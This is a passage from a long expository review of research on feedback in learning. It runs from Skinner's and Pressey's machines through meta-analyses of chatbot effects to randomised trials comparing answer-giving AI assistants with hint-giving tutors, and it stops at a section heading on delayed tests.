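For older students, Skinner built a machine that kept them from seeing the correct answer before writing their own, or changing what they had written afterwards. The student read a question through a window that hid one corner of the frame and wrote an answer on a strip of paper. Lifting a lever slid the written answer under a transparent cover and revealed the correct one in the corner. Lessons printed as books had no such control, and it was still unclear how much that mattered.

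Anderson, Kulhavy and Andre (1971), in *Feedback procedures in programmed instruction*, tested this by letting some students look at the correct answer before they responded. These students benefited less from feedback than those who saw the answer only afterwards. In their follow-up, *Conditions under which feedback facilitates learning from programmed lessons* (1972), 119 college students worked through an introduction to population genetics on a computer. Students did significantly better on the test that followed if the lesson had shown the correct answer after their response rather than before it.

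Both arrangements supply the same correct answer, so the difference comes from what students do before they see it. A student who sees the answer first can copy it without understanding the question. Raymond Kulhavy, one of the three, later argued that feedback teaches mainly by correcting errors, which it can do only if students cannot copy the answer. AI assistants that require students to answer first apply the same rule.

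The 1972 experiment also showed that students who received feedback on every question did not do significantly better than students who received none. One likely reason is that programmed lessons led students to the right answer most of the time, so feedback had little to correct. If so, two of Skinner's principles work against each other, because students gain less from checking each answer when a lesson prevents most mistakes.

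People also learn from answering questions without feedback, as the wartime soldiers who recited the phonetic alphabet had shown. Karpicke (2025), a review of research on retrieval, reports that taking a test has large effects on learning even if students get neither feedback nor a chance to restudy. In the experiments by Butler and colleagues, a day after the first test, students correctly answered 31 per cent of the questions they had only read about, 51 per cent of those on which they had been tested without feedback, and 70 per cent of those on which they had also received feedback. By a rough division, testing accounts for 20 of the 39 percentage points gained and feedback for the rest. After a week, in the second experiment, testing accounted for 16 of 39. A student who copies gives up most of the gain from testing, and the 1971 and 1972 results suggest that copying also reduces the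 gain from feedback.

Copying first worked better on at least one task. Pinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Copying Before, Copying After, and Guessing on Acquisition Rate*, taught people to type a specific three-letter code for each symbol they saw. People learned more efficiently if they copied the code before trying to produce it than if they saw it after making an error. The codes were arbitrary, so a beginner could not recall them or work them out. If any letter could appear in any position, a first guess would have a 1 in 17,576 chance of being right. In genetics, a student can usually reason part of the way to an answer, so an early attempt is more useful.

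### Immediate and delayed feedback

In the early 1960s, Yvonne Brackbill and her colleagues found that learners remembered more when feedback came a little late, which psychologists named the delay-retention effect. Behaviourists had expected delay to weaken feedback. They reasoned that if "right" works on a student as food works on a hungry pigeon, it should follow the response at once, as Skinner insisted. Other researchers found the effect with delays of a day or two and final tests a week later. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, trace the research from Brackbill onward, through experiments with delays from fifteen seconds to four days.

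Kulhavy and others explained the effect by interference. A student who has just chosen a wrong answer still has it in mind, and it competes with the correct one. After a delay the error has faded, so the correction is easier to learn. A second explanation is spacing. People remember material better if they see it on separate occasions than twice in quick succession, and delayed feedback lets students see the question and its answer again on a separate occasion.

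If delayed feedback works by letting errors fade, it should help only with questions the student first got wrong, but if it works by spacing, it should also help with those the student first got right. Butler and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in two experiments. In the first, 48 students received feedback either straight after each question or ten minutes after the test, and took the final test the next day. In the second, 40 students received feedback immediately on some questions and a day later on others, and took the final test a week after the first session. In both experiments, each feedback message stayed on the screen for ten seconds, whether the student had been right or wrong.

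| Treatment of the question | Correct a day later, first experiment (%) | Correct a week later, second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No first test | 31 | 26 |
| First test, no feedback | 51 | 42 |
| First test, immediate feedback | 68 | 60 |
| First test, delayed feedback | 73 | 70 |

The five-point advantage for delay in the first experiment could have been due to chance, but the ten-point advantage in the second was significant, with an effect size of 0.47. Both advantages are much smaller than the gap between feedback of any kind and none. In the first experiment, delay helped only with questions that students had originally answered correctly, which fits the spacing explanation. In the second, it also helped with questions they had answered incorrectly, so the fading of errors may also have contributed.

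Smith and Kimball found stronger support for spacing when they had people recall trivia facts. Delaying the feedback made people more likely to repeat their initially correct answers on the final test, but it made little difference to whether they corrected their errors. This result is hard to explain if feedback only corrects mistakes. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) argue that researchers neglected the benefit of feedback for correct answers after they stopped thinking of feedback as a reward. They found that immediate feedback also greatly improved later recall of answers that students had got right but were unsure about. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

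Delayed feedback often differs from immediate feedback in more than timing, which weakens the case for delay itself. In the second experiment by Butler and colleagues, students saw the questions with delayed feedback on two days before the final test and those with immediate feedback on only one, so the delayed questions got an extra, though short, study session. A teacher could get the same benefit by giving immediate feedback and reviewing the test the next day, as Angell had done with his punchboard class.

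The delayed feedback also came six days before the final test, while the immediate feedback came seven days before. In a 2009 study of vocabulary learning, Janet Metcalfe, Nate Kornell and Bridgid Finn made the interval between feedback and final test the same for both conditions. College students then learned as much from immediate feedback as from delayed, but sixth graders still learned more from delayed feedback. For adults, part of the reported advantage of delayed feedback may therefore come from having less time to forget.

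The skill a student is learning may also matter. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) point out that most research on feedback has tested adults in laboratories on their memory for material such as word lists. They studied children solving mathematics problems. Immediate right/wrong feedback helped children who had not been taught a correct method, but children who had just learned one did worse with feedback than without it. Feedback after every problem may distract a child who already knows what to do.

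### Choosing until right or being shown the answer

Telling learners only that an answer is wrong does little to help them find the right one. In a 2005 experiment on learning foreign words, Harold Pashler and colleagues found that people who saw the correct answer after an error later recalled almost six times as much as people who got no feedback on their errors. Telling people only whether they were right or wrong was much less effective. In *Feedback Types in Programmed Instruction* (2007), Jaehnig and Miller likewise found the least support for right-or-wrong feedback in programmed lessons. Pressey's answer-until-correct procedure avoids this problem, but showing students the answer would also avoid it and take less time.

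The best-known modern version of Pressey's procedure is the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique, a scratch-off form developed by Michael Epstein and his colleagues. The student scratches an opaque film off the chosen option on a printed sheet, and a mark beneath it shows whether the choice is right. If it is wrong, the student scratches another. Epstein's group claimed three advantages: the feedback is immediate, students process it actively, and the last response to every question is correct. Pressey had made the third argument about 75 years earlier, based on the law of recency.

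Dihoff, Brosvic and Epstein (2003), in *The role of feedback during academic testing*, tested the form with students who took five quizzes and then a 50-question final examination two weeks later. Students did best on the final questions that they had first answered with immediate feedback. On these questions they were also more confident, repeated fewer of their errors, and remembered their first answers more accurately. Their better memory of those answers counts against the idea that students must forget an error before they can correct it.

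Students in the scratch-off condition got feedback immediately and had to keep choosing, while those in the delayed condition read the correct answers the next day, so the advantage could have come from the immediate feedback or from the search for the right answer. Butler and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. Some students saw the question again for ten seconds with their own answer and the correct one. Others, after a wrong choice, saw the word "incorrect" for four seconds and had to choose again until they were right, then saw the same ten-second display.

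The two procedures produced almost identical results. Students got 71 per cent correct on the final test with both procedures in the first experiment, and 64 and 65 per cent in the second. Any benefit from searching should appear on questions that students had first got wrong, so the psychologists then looked only at those. In the first experiment, students who were shown the answer later corrected 53 per cent of these errors, and those who had to find it corrected 52 per cent. In the second, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent.

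Searching for the right answer took extra time. In the first experiment, students found it on the first try for 63 per cent of the questions and on the second for another 12 per cent. The rest took three to six tries. Students who missed a question therefore made about two and a half wrong choices on average and spent about ten seconds reading the word "incorrect", besides the time they took to choose again. After one wrong choice, they were right on the next try about a third of the time, compared with one in five by chance, so they were drawing on partial knowledge. But using that knowledge did not help them remember the answer later.

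Butler and colleagues suggested that the harm of choosing several wrong options might cancel the benefit of thinking again. Their figures allow only a weak test of this. A week later, students who had searched for the right answer typed an earlier wrong option 15 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for those who had been shown the answer. This difference could easily be due to chance.

They also offered an explanation for why scratch-off forms do better in classrooms than in their laboratory. Their students had to look at every feedback message for the full ten seconds. When a teacher returns a marked paper, students can skim it, and many look only at what they got wrong, so they miss the benefit of confirming a correct answer that they were unsure of. On their account, scratch-off forms have an advantage in class because they make students read the feedback on every question.

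Butler and colleagues proposed a way to get the same attention without the form. The teacher would keep the original test papers for marking and, at the next class, give each student a photocopy of their own unmarked paper to correct for partial credit. This would delay feedback while giving students a reason to go through every answer, but they did not test the procedure. They also warned that students who wait too long for a paper may care only about the grade.

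## Reviews that pool many studies

Experiments on feedback have had conflicting results on delay and on who benefits, and many had fewer than a hundred students. A meta-analysis combines such experiments by averaging their effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. Suppose the effect is 0.6 in a study of 200 students, 0.3 in a study of 100, and −0.3 in another study of 100. Weighted by size, the average is (200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3 − 100 × 0.3) ÷ 400 = 0.3. The average is positive even though students in one of the three studies did worse with the treatment.

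Most recent reviews assume that the true effect differs from one setting to another, and they estimate how widely it varies. If true effects average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, the treatment does harm in about one setting in five. Reviewers therefore look for study features associated with larger or smaller effects. Such comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than a difference within one experiment, because studies that share one feature may also share others that explain the difference.

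### Timing, copying and harm

Kulik and Kulik (1988), in *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning*, pooled 53 studies and found that the best timing for feedback depended on the kind of study. Immediate feedback usually did better in studies with real classroom quizzes and course material, while delayed feedback usually did better in experiments on how well students learned the content of a test. Smith and Kimball note that delayed feedback did better in seven of the eight controlled multiple-choice studies in the review. Results from laboratory studies of list learning were mixed and varied with the design.

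One probable reason for the split is that delayed feedback in a test-content experiment also serves as spaced review, and the experimenter makes sure everyone reads it. In a class, students may only skim a quiz returned days later, and a misunderstanding from Monday's quiz may already have made Wednesday's lesson harder to follow. Angell's chemistry students, who did better with punchboards than with next-day results, fit the classroom pattern. A single average for all 53 studies would hide this split.

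In 1991 Robert Bangert-Drowns and three colleagues, including both Kuliks, reviewed studies of feedback in "test-like events", where students answer questions and then learn how they did. The 58 effect sizes they collected from 40 reports averaged 0.26. Feedback helped less when students could see the answer before responding, as Anderson and his colleagues had found in their experiments on programmed lessons. Telling students only whether they were right had an average effect of −0.08, compared with 0.22 for giving the correct answer and 0.53 each for explaining the answer and having students answer until they were correct.

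The last figure rests on only four effect sizes, so it is weak evidence in Pressey's favor. The direct comparison by Butler and colleagues deserves more weight because it held the questions, the students and the delay constant. It found no advantage in searching for the right answer.

Feedback can also make people worse at a task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. The average effect was 0.41, but more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. That is more than chance would produce. Each effect size came from about 39 observations on average, and if the true effect were 0.41 everywhere, only about one in ten studies of that size would show a negative result.

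Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by directing attention. It helps when it draws attention to the task, and it helps less, or does harm, when it draws attention to the self, as praise or a comparison with classmates can. Pressey's machine made no comment on the student, which was a strength on this theory. Kluger and DeNisi's review measured performance, which is broader than learning, so it does not show that a third of feedback interventions reduce what people remember later.

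The largest of these reviews, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), pooled 994 effect sizes from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.48. The effect depended mainly on how much information the feedback contained. Rewards and punishments, which tell a student little about the task, averaged 0.24. Feedback that marked an answer right or wrong and gave the correct one averaged 0.46. Feedback that also addressed the student's approach to the task averaged 0.99.

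Like the 1991 review, this ranking places explanation above a bare signal. The size of the gap is less certain, because the studies with rich feedback may also have had longer lessons, more attentive teachers or tests closer to what students had practised.

### Averages for chatbots

An AI assistant can give the kind of detailed explanation that did best in these reviews, but it can also give the answer before the student has tried. Since 2025, several teams have pooled experiments on chatbots and student achievement. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 69 articles from 2022 to 2024, 62 of which could be pooled. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a similar review in May 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) used stricter limits and kept 22 publications. *Transforming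 Learning or Empty Promise?* (Zhang) pooled 52 studies of generative AI in general.

Two reviews each cover one subject. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) cover mathematics in *LLAMA LIMA*, which they update as new experiments appear. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) examine exam results in programming courses in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI*.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average effect size |
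|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 52 | 1.19 |
| Wang and Fan (since retracted) | 51 | 0.87 |
| Deng and colleagues | 62 | 0.70 |
| Doo and Park | 22 | 0.57 |
| *LLAMA LIMA*, third version (mathematics) | 24 | 0.40 |
| Maier and colleagues (programming) | 10 | 0.14 |

The top averages in the table are very large for education. An effect of 1.19 would put the average student with AI ahead of about 88 per cent of students without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes with standardised tests, and an average of 0.29 for structured tutoring by people. Short experiments with tests written for the lesson usually find bigger effects than trials with standardised tests, so the comparison with 0.10 is a strict one. Even so, a chatbot that students use as they choose would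 have to be two to four times as effective as a human tutor to produce the top three averages.

In *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students to compare feedback from AI with feedback from people. They found an average difference of 0.25 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and a large advantage for AI, so the result does not establish that the two are equally good.

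### What the pooled studies measured

Critics of the large averages make two main objections. First, a student who uses an assistant during the final task may do better work without having learned anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) compares this with cramming, which can produce a good mark the next day but little knowledge a month later. It also objects that Deng and colleagues reported gains in academic performance under a title about learning. Second, the students with the chatbot often got more help of every kind, so the comparison does not isolate the chatbot's effect. Little's machine sections in 1934 had the same problem, because their students also sat make-up tests.

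Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, set three minimum conditions for interpreting such a study: a precise account of what the chatbot group did, an equally clear account of what the other group did, and a valid measure of learning. They checked a subset of the studies that Deng and colleagues had pooled and found that only a small minority met all three. They concluded that the pooled average might overstate or understate the benefit.

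*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) then examined all 62 studies, which contained 63 comparisons. In 14 of these, the researchers asked students about outcomes such as motivation or confidence, which Deng and colleagues also reviewed, and did not measure learning directly. In seven, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT on the final test. In one of those seven, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it unaided. One comparison was unclear, and the other 41 had a direct test of learning without the chatbot.

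Assisted tests seem to explain only part of the 0.70. Of the 48 comparisons with a direct test, seven were assisted. If all 48 counted equally towards the average and those seven had a very large average effect of 1.5, the other 41 would still average about 0.56.

Unequal teaching is a more widespread problem. Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had the same general kind of instruction, so that if ChatGPT gave one group feedback, the other also got feedback from some source. They judged that the groups matched in 11 of the 63 comparisons and did not match in 19. In 18 of those 19, the difference in teaching favoured the ChatGPT group. The papers did not describe the teaching well enough to judge the other 33. The ChatGPT group did significantly better on 27 of the 41 unassisted tests, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm equal instruction, practice and study time in only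 one of those 27.

Much of this criticism concerns information the papers left out. When Lawson and colleagues gave every unclear case the benefit of the doubt, 43 of the 63 comparisons passed. An unequal comparison can still be useful to a school whose only options are a chatbot that gives feedback or no feedback at all, because it estimates how much the whole package helps. But it cannot show whether a worksheet with the answers on the back, or a punchboard, would have done as well.

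Deng and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. They acknowledged weak baseline controls, poorly justified sample sizes and simple measures of learning in their review. A possible defence is that they, like Wang and Fan, called their main outcome "performance". Lawson and colleagues reject this defence because Deng's title is a question about learning, and Wang and Fan recommended ChatGPT for supporting learning.

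According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, the journal retracted Wang and Fan's review on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editors' confidence in its analysis and conclusions. Lawson and colleagues found that the 51 papers the review analysed included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a paper with no comparison group and another meta-analysis. In two more, the students never used ChatGPT themselves.

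The averages may also be inflated because unpublished results are missing. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found a benefit, and journals are more likely to accept it. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a reanalysis of Wang and Fan's data, found no evidence of any effect after correcting for this bias. František Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, extended the check to 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme variation between studies. Such corrections rely on assumptions about which studies are missing, and wide variation makes them less reliable. The mathematics and programming reviews found no sign of publication bias in their learning results, but with 24 and 10 studies they could easily have missed it.

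### Results from unassisted tests

The review of programming courses separates assisted from unassisted tests most clearly. Maier and colleagues pooled 11 effect sizes from 10 studies with 1,069 participants. In three studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and the average effect was 0.76. In the other seven, no student could use AI in the exam, and the average effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Whether the exam allowed AI accounted for nearly half of the variation between studies. The type of tool, the programming language, the length of the course and the level of the students explained none of it.

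Seven studies cannot show that AI has no effect on learning to program. The interval includes both a moderate loss and a modest gain, and only four of the ten studies were randomised experiments. But the contrast does show that the assisted exams raised the overall average to 0.14, a figure that would mislead a teacher whose students sit a closed exam.

Contractor and Reyes report a more favourable average. They compared their own randomised trial, in which students took every test without AI, with 24 estimates from 14 other experiments on learning with AI. The average across those 14 was 0.19, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They treat these experiments separately from the larger body of research on how well people work while the AI is available. Their average is within the range Maier and colleagues found for unassisted programming exams, so the two results are compatible, and it is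 about a quarter of Deng's average.

Contractor and Reyes warn that averaging the results of experiments on AI and learning hides differences between them. Some tested chatbots that had been altered to give hints instead of solutions, or that responded only after a student had attempted the problem. Some compared AI with a strong alternative, such as active teaching in class or a human tutor, and others with ordinary study. In many, students chose how long to work, so a gain might look small because they finished faster or large because they studied longer.

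## Randomised trials of learning with AI assistants

Researchers have studied whether AI assistants help people learn by giving one to some participants, nearly always chosen at random, and then testing everyone without it. The results range from clear harm to gains as large as those from an hour with a human tutor.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two AI assistants with ordinary revision in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice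 problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

The sessions differed only in the practice period. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook, while the others had laptops running one of two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and was told to help with the problem and do as the student asked. GPT Tutor had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the teachers. It was told to ask for the student's work before helping, to give hints in small steps, and never to give the full solution.

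| Group | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam minutes later (an effect size of about −0.20). Students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and no better in the exam. That null exam result is fairly precise, since the interval around it includes gains of no more than about 0.08 standard deviations. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm seen with GPT Base. It also told students whether an answer was right, so they could keep offering answers until one was accepted, as on a punchboard, which may account for some of the high practice scores.

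GPT Base could have harmed learning by misleading students or by letting them copy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but not scores on the matching exam problems, which would also have fallen if students had learned the faulty methods. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores by a similar amount, although students should have caught them more easily. This suggests that many students copied without checking, and their most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

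The evidence for copying is good but indirect. GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered more. Students also misjudged their own results. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

At Harvard, a tutor with similar instructions did much better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) describes a trial by the physicist Gregory Kestin and his colleagues with 194 students in a large undergraduate physics course. Each student had one lesson with the tutor and one in class, and the two groups took them in opposite orders. The class was a demanding comparison, because Kestin has students work on problems together and get feedback before any explanation. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4,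 used the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. According to the public broadcaster KQED, it was also instructed to get students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer.

On a test right after each lesson, the median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class. Because the trial had no group with a plain chatbot, we can't tell how much of the difference came from asking students to try first. Students with the tutor could also set their own pace and ask as many questions as they liked, which nobody can do in a large class.

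### Adults with an assistant that gives answers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a tool they had never used. They paid 52 people $150 each to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding bugs and the ideas behind Trio.

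The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74. The gap was largest on finding bugs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which probably taught them what Trio's errors look like. The assistant helped people finish, since everyone who had it completed both programs and four of the 26 without it did not. But it saved no significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it.

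Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a little, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
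| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

These figures are suggestive at best, as the highest score is the average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates trials that randomise access to AI from studies that only observe how people use it, and this table is the second kind of evidence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of each group reported at least seven years of coding.

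In all three higher-scoring patterns, people asked the assistant for explanations or asked it about concepts. In an early pilot on another recruitment site, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Around a quarter still did after stricter warnings, so the researchers switched to a site where they could record screens.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a stronger model, GPT-5, in three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans solved twelve fraction problems and then three more without help. For the first twelve, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the others worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 each solution, so its answers were accurate, and people could get one by typing "answer?". Anyone in either group who submitted a wrong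 answer saw the correct solution. The comparison group's arrangement was therefore close to Pressey's, with feedback only after an attempt.

People with GPT-5 solved more of the practice problems and skipped fewer than people without it. On the last three problems, they solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak solvers with GPT-5 could meet that threshold by copying.

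The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by screening them on an easy pretest before anyone had the assistant. The gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent (an effect size of −0.20), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found lower scores without the assistant.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those asked said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. The few people who ignored the assistant did best, at 89 per cent. All the groups had done equally well on the pretest, but the hint users may have been more motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In that experiment, people solving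 logic puzzles with a simulated assistant asked for more help when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

### Tutoring that starts from a mistake

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's platform and received help only if they answered the first question in a unit wrongly. The help was either a hint that Eedi had written in advance or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and a person checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent.

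| Help after the first mistake | Right on the second try (%) | Right on the first question of the next unit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0 | 66.2 |

The last column is the unassisted measure, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The evidence for its advantage over written hints is much stronger. The supervisors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and later found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. When they intervened, they most often changed the pace, because pupils lost patience when LearnLM kept asking questions after they had the answer. The trial therefore tested LearnLM with teacher supervision,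 and pupils using it alone might have done worse.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a supervisor. In summer 2026 it gave 2,383 students a pretest for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The students then spent an hour with one of thirteen AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call or, as a control, watching videos unrelated to the test. Each AI tutor was a general model with short instructions and little other software. The tutors worked from the students' mistakes on the pretest, and the final test had new questions.

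Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or about 0.38 of the standard deviation of gains. That is one and a half to two extra right answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, a difference within the researchers' limits for equivalence, though the verbal section on its own did not meet that standard. The control group watched an hour of unrelated videos instead of studying. An hour with a book of practice questions might have closed part of their gap with the AI-tutored students.

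The same data are relevant to Pressey's original interest in speed. In the mathematics sessions, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right made larger gains. This suggests that quick replies may help mainly by letting students fit more practice into the hour, but these are correlations, and the fast and slow tutors were different models.

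Two smaller results also favour AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those with no help. Help written by human tutors did about as well as ChatGPT's. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) covers trials of Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16. Students with Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, and those revising as usual averaged 11.39, an effect size of 0.33. But 31 per cent of the students never took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

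### Why practice scores and test scores move apart

A practice score earned with an assistant combines what the student can do with what the assistant supplies. Suppose a student can solve four problems out of ten. Working alone, she tries all ten, gets six wrong, studies the solutions, and can then solve six on a similar test. With an assistant, she solves the same four and asks it for the other six answers, five of which are right. She scores nine in practice instead of four, but she has only practised what she already knew, so she still solves four on the test, two fewer than if she had worked alone.

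The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulty" for the kind of work she skipped. Recalling an answer, producing one before seeing it and spreading study over several days all tend to lower scores during study and raise them later. An assistant that removes the difficulty therefore improves scores during study, which are the easiest to see. The experiments with printed and computer lessons had already shown this effect when students looked at the answer before responding.

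AI assistance can also harm later performance by making people more likely to give up. When Liu and colleagues took GPT-5 away, people skipped more problems, which counted as unsolved. In their first experiment, the gap in problems solved was 17 percentage points and the gap in skipping was 9, so giving up would explain only about half of the harm even if everyone who skipped a problem could have solved it. The researchers also removed the assistant without warning, which may have discouraged people in a way that a planned exam would not.

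Study time also matters. Some of the trials that found gains gave every group the same fixed time to study, so students with AI could not finish early. Where people could stop when the task was done, those with an assistant often studied less. Study time cannot be the whole explanation, because Turkish students with GPT Base did worse within a class period of fixed length. Their practice marks counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy even when they had time to spare.

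Immediate and later scores can also rise together. On the Eedi platform, pupils with a human tutor outscored those with written hints by 26 percentage points on the second try and by 4.5 points on the next unit. Most of the immediate advantage came from help with that one question, and a smaller part came from learning. Judging the tutors by the second try alone would therefore have overstated how much pupils learned from them.

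### When the help comes

If copying is what harms learning, making students wait for the assistant should help. Education researchers call the underlying problem the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) divides it into when to step in and how much to reveal. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested the timing in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. In February 2025, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook for a test that paid 25 cents per right answer. One group had only the text, another also had a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

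Fischer and colleagues had predicted that reading first would work better, but it did worse. Students with the tutor throughout beat the text-only group by 0.34 standard deviations, while those who had to read first beat it by 0.13, which could be chance. The 0.21 gap between the two tutor groups fell just short of the usual standard for significance. Students with the tutor throughout still read for nearly six minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to read first sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened.

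This result is not evidence against an answer-first design. The delay made students read but did not require them to answer anything. It also cut their time with the tutor from 25 minutes to 15, so they got less help as well as later help. The tutor had no test answers to give away, so it usually answered questions with explanations. Students who had said they rarely put off work gained more, although the differences between such subgroups were weak.

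Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a trial in which more than 200 students from chess clubs trained for three months with an AI tutor built for the experiment. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group received tips at moments the system chose. The other received the same tips and could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. The first group's performance improved by 64 per cent and the second's by 30 per cent. Tests some weeks after the training still showed a gap.

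Students gradually used the button more, and by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews they said they knew this was bad for them. INSEAD Knowledge stresses that the two designs differed only slightly. Both groups trained with the system, so the trial cannot show whether on-demand help was worse than none. It also did not test the remedies that Hamsa Bastani now suggests, such as a 30-second wait before a hint or a cap on requests.

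The two trials are easier to reconcile if the kind of help and the length of use matter as much as the timing. The Berlin students spent 25 minutes with a tutor that explained a text, while the chess players had three months with a button that could make their decisions for them. The Berlin trial, a single laboratory session, was too short to show a habit that takes weeks to form.

Hints may also have drawbacks. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a randomised physics experiment with 121 students, in which some received AI-recommended hints and others received worked answers with explanations. Among the top third of students, hints lowered scores on a measure of self-regulated learning, meaning how well students plan and check their own study, by 0.48 standard deviations. Worked answers lowered them by 0.97, but the experiment was too small to show that the two effects differed.

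None of these trials isolates the effect of having to answer first, as Pressey's machine required. A trial that did would give two groups the same assistant, information and time, and require only one group to commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's.

### Tests weeks later

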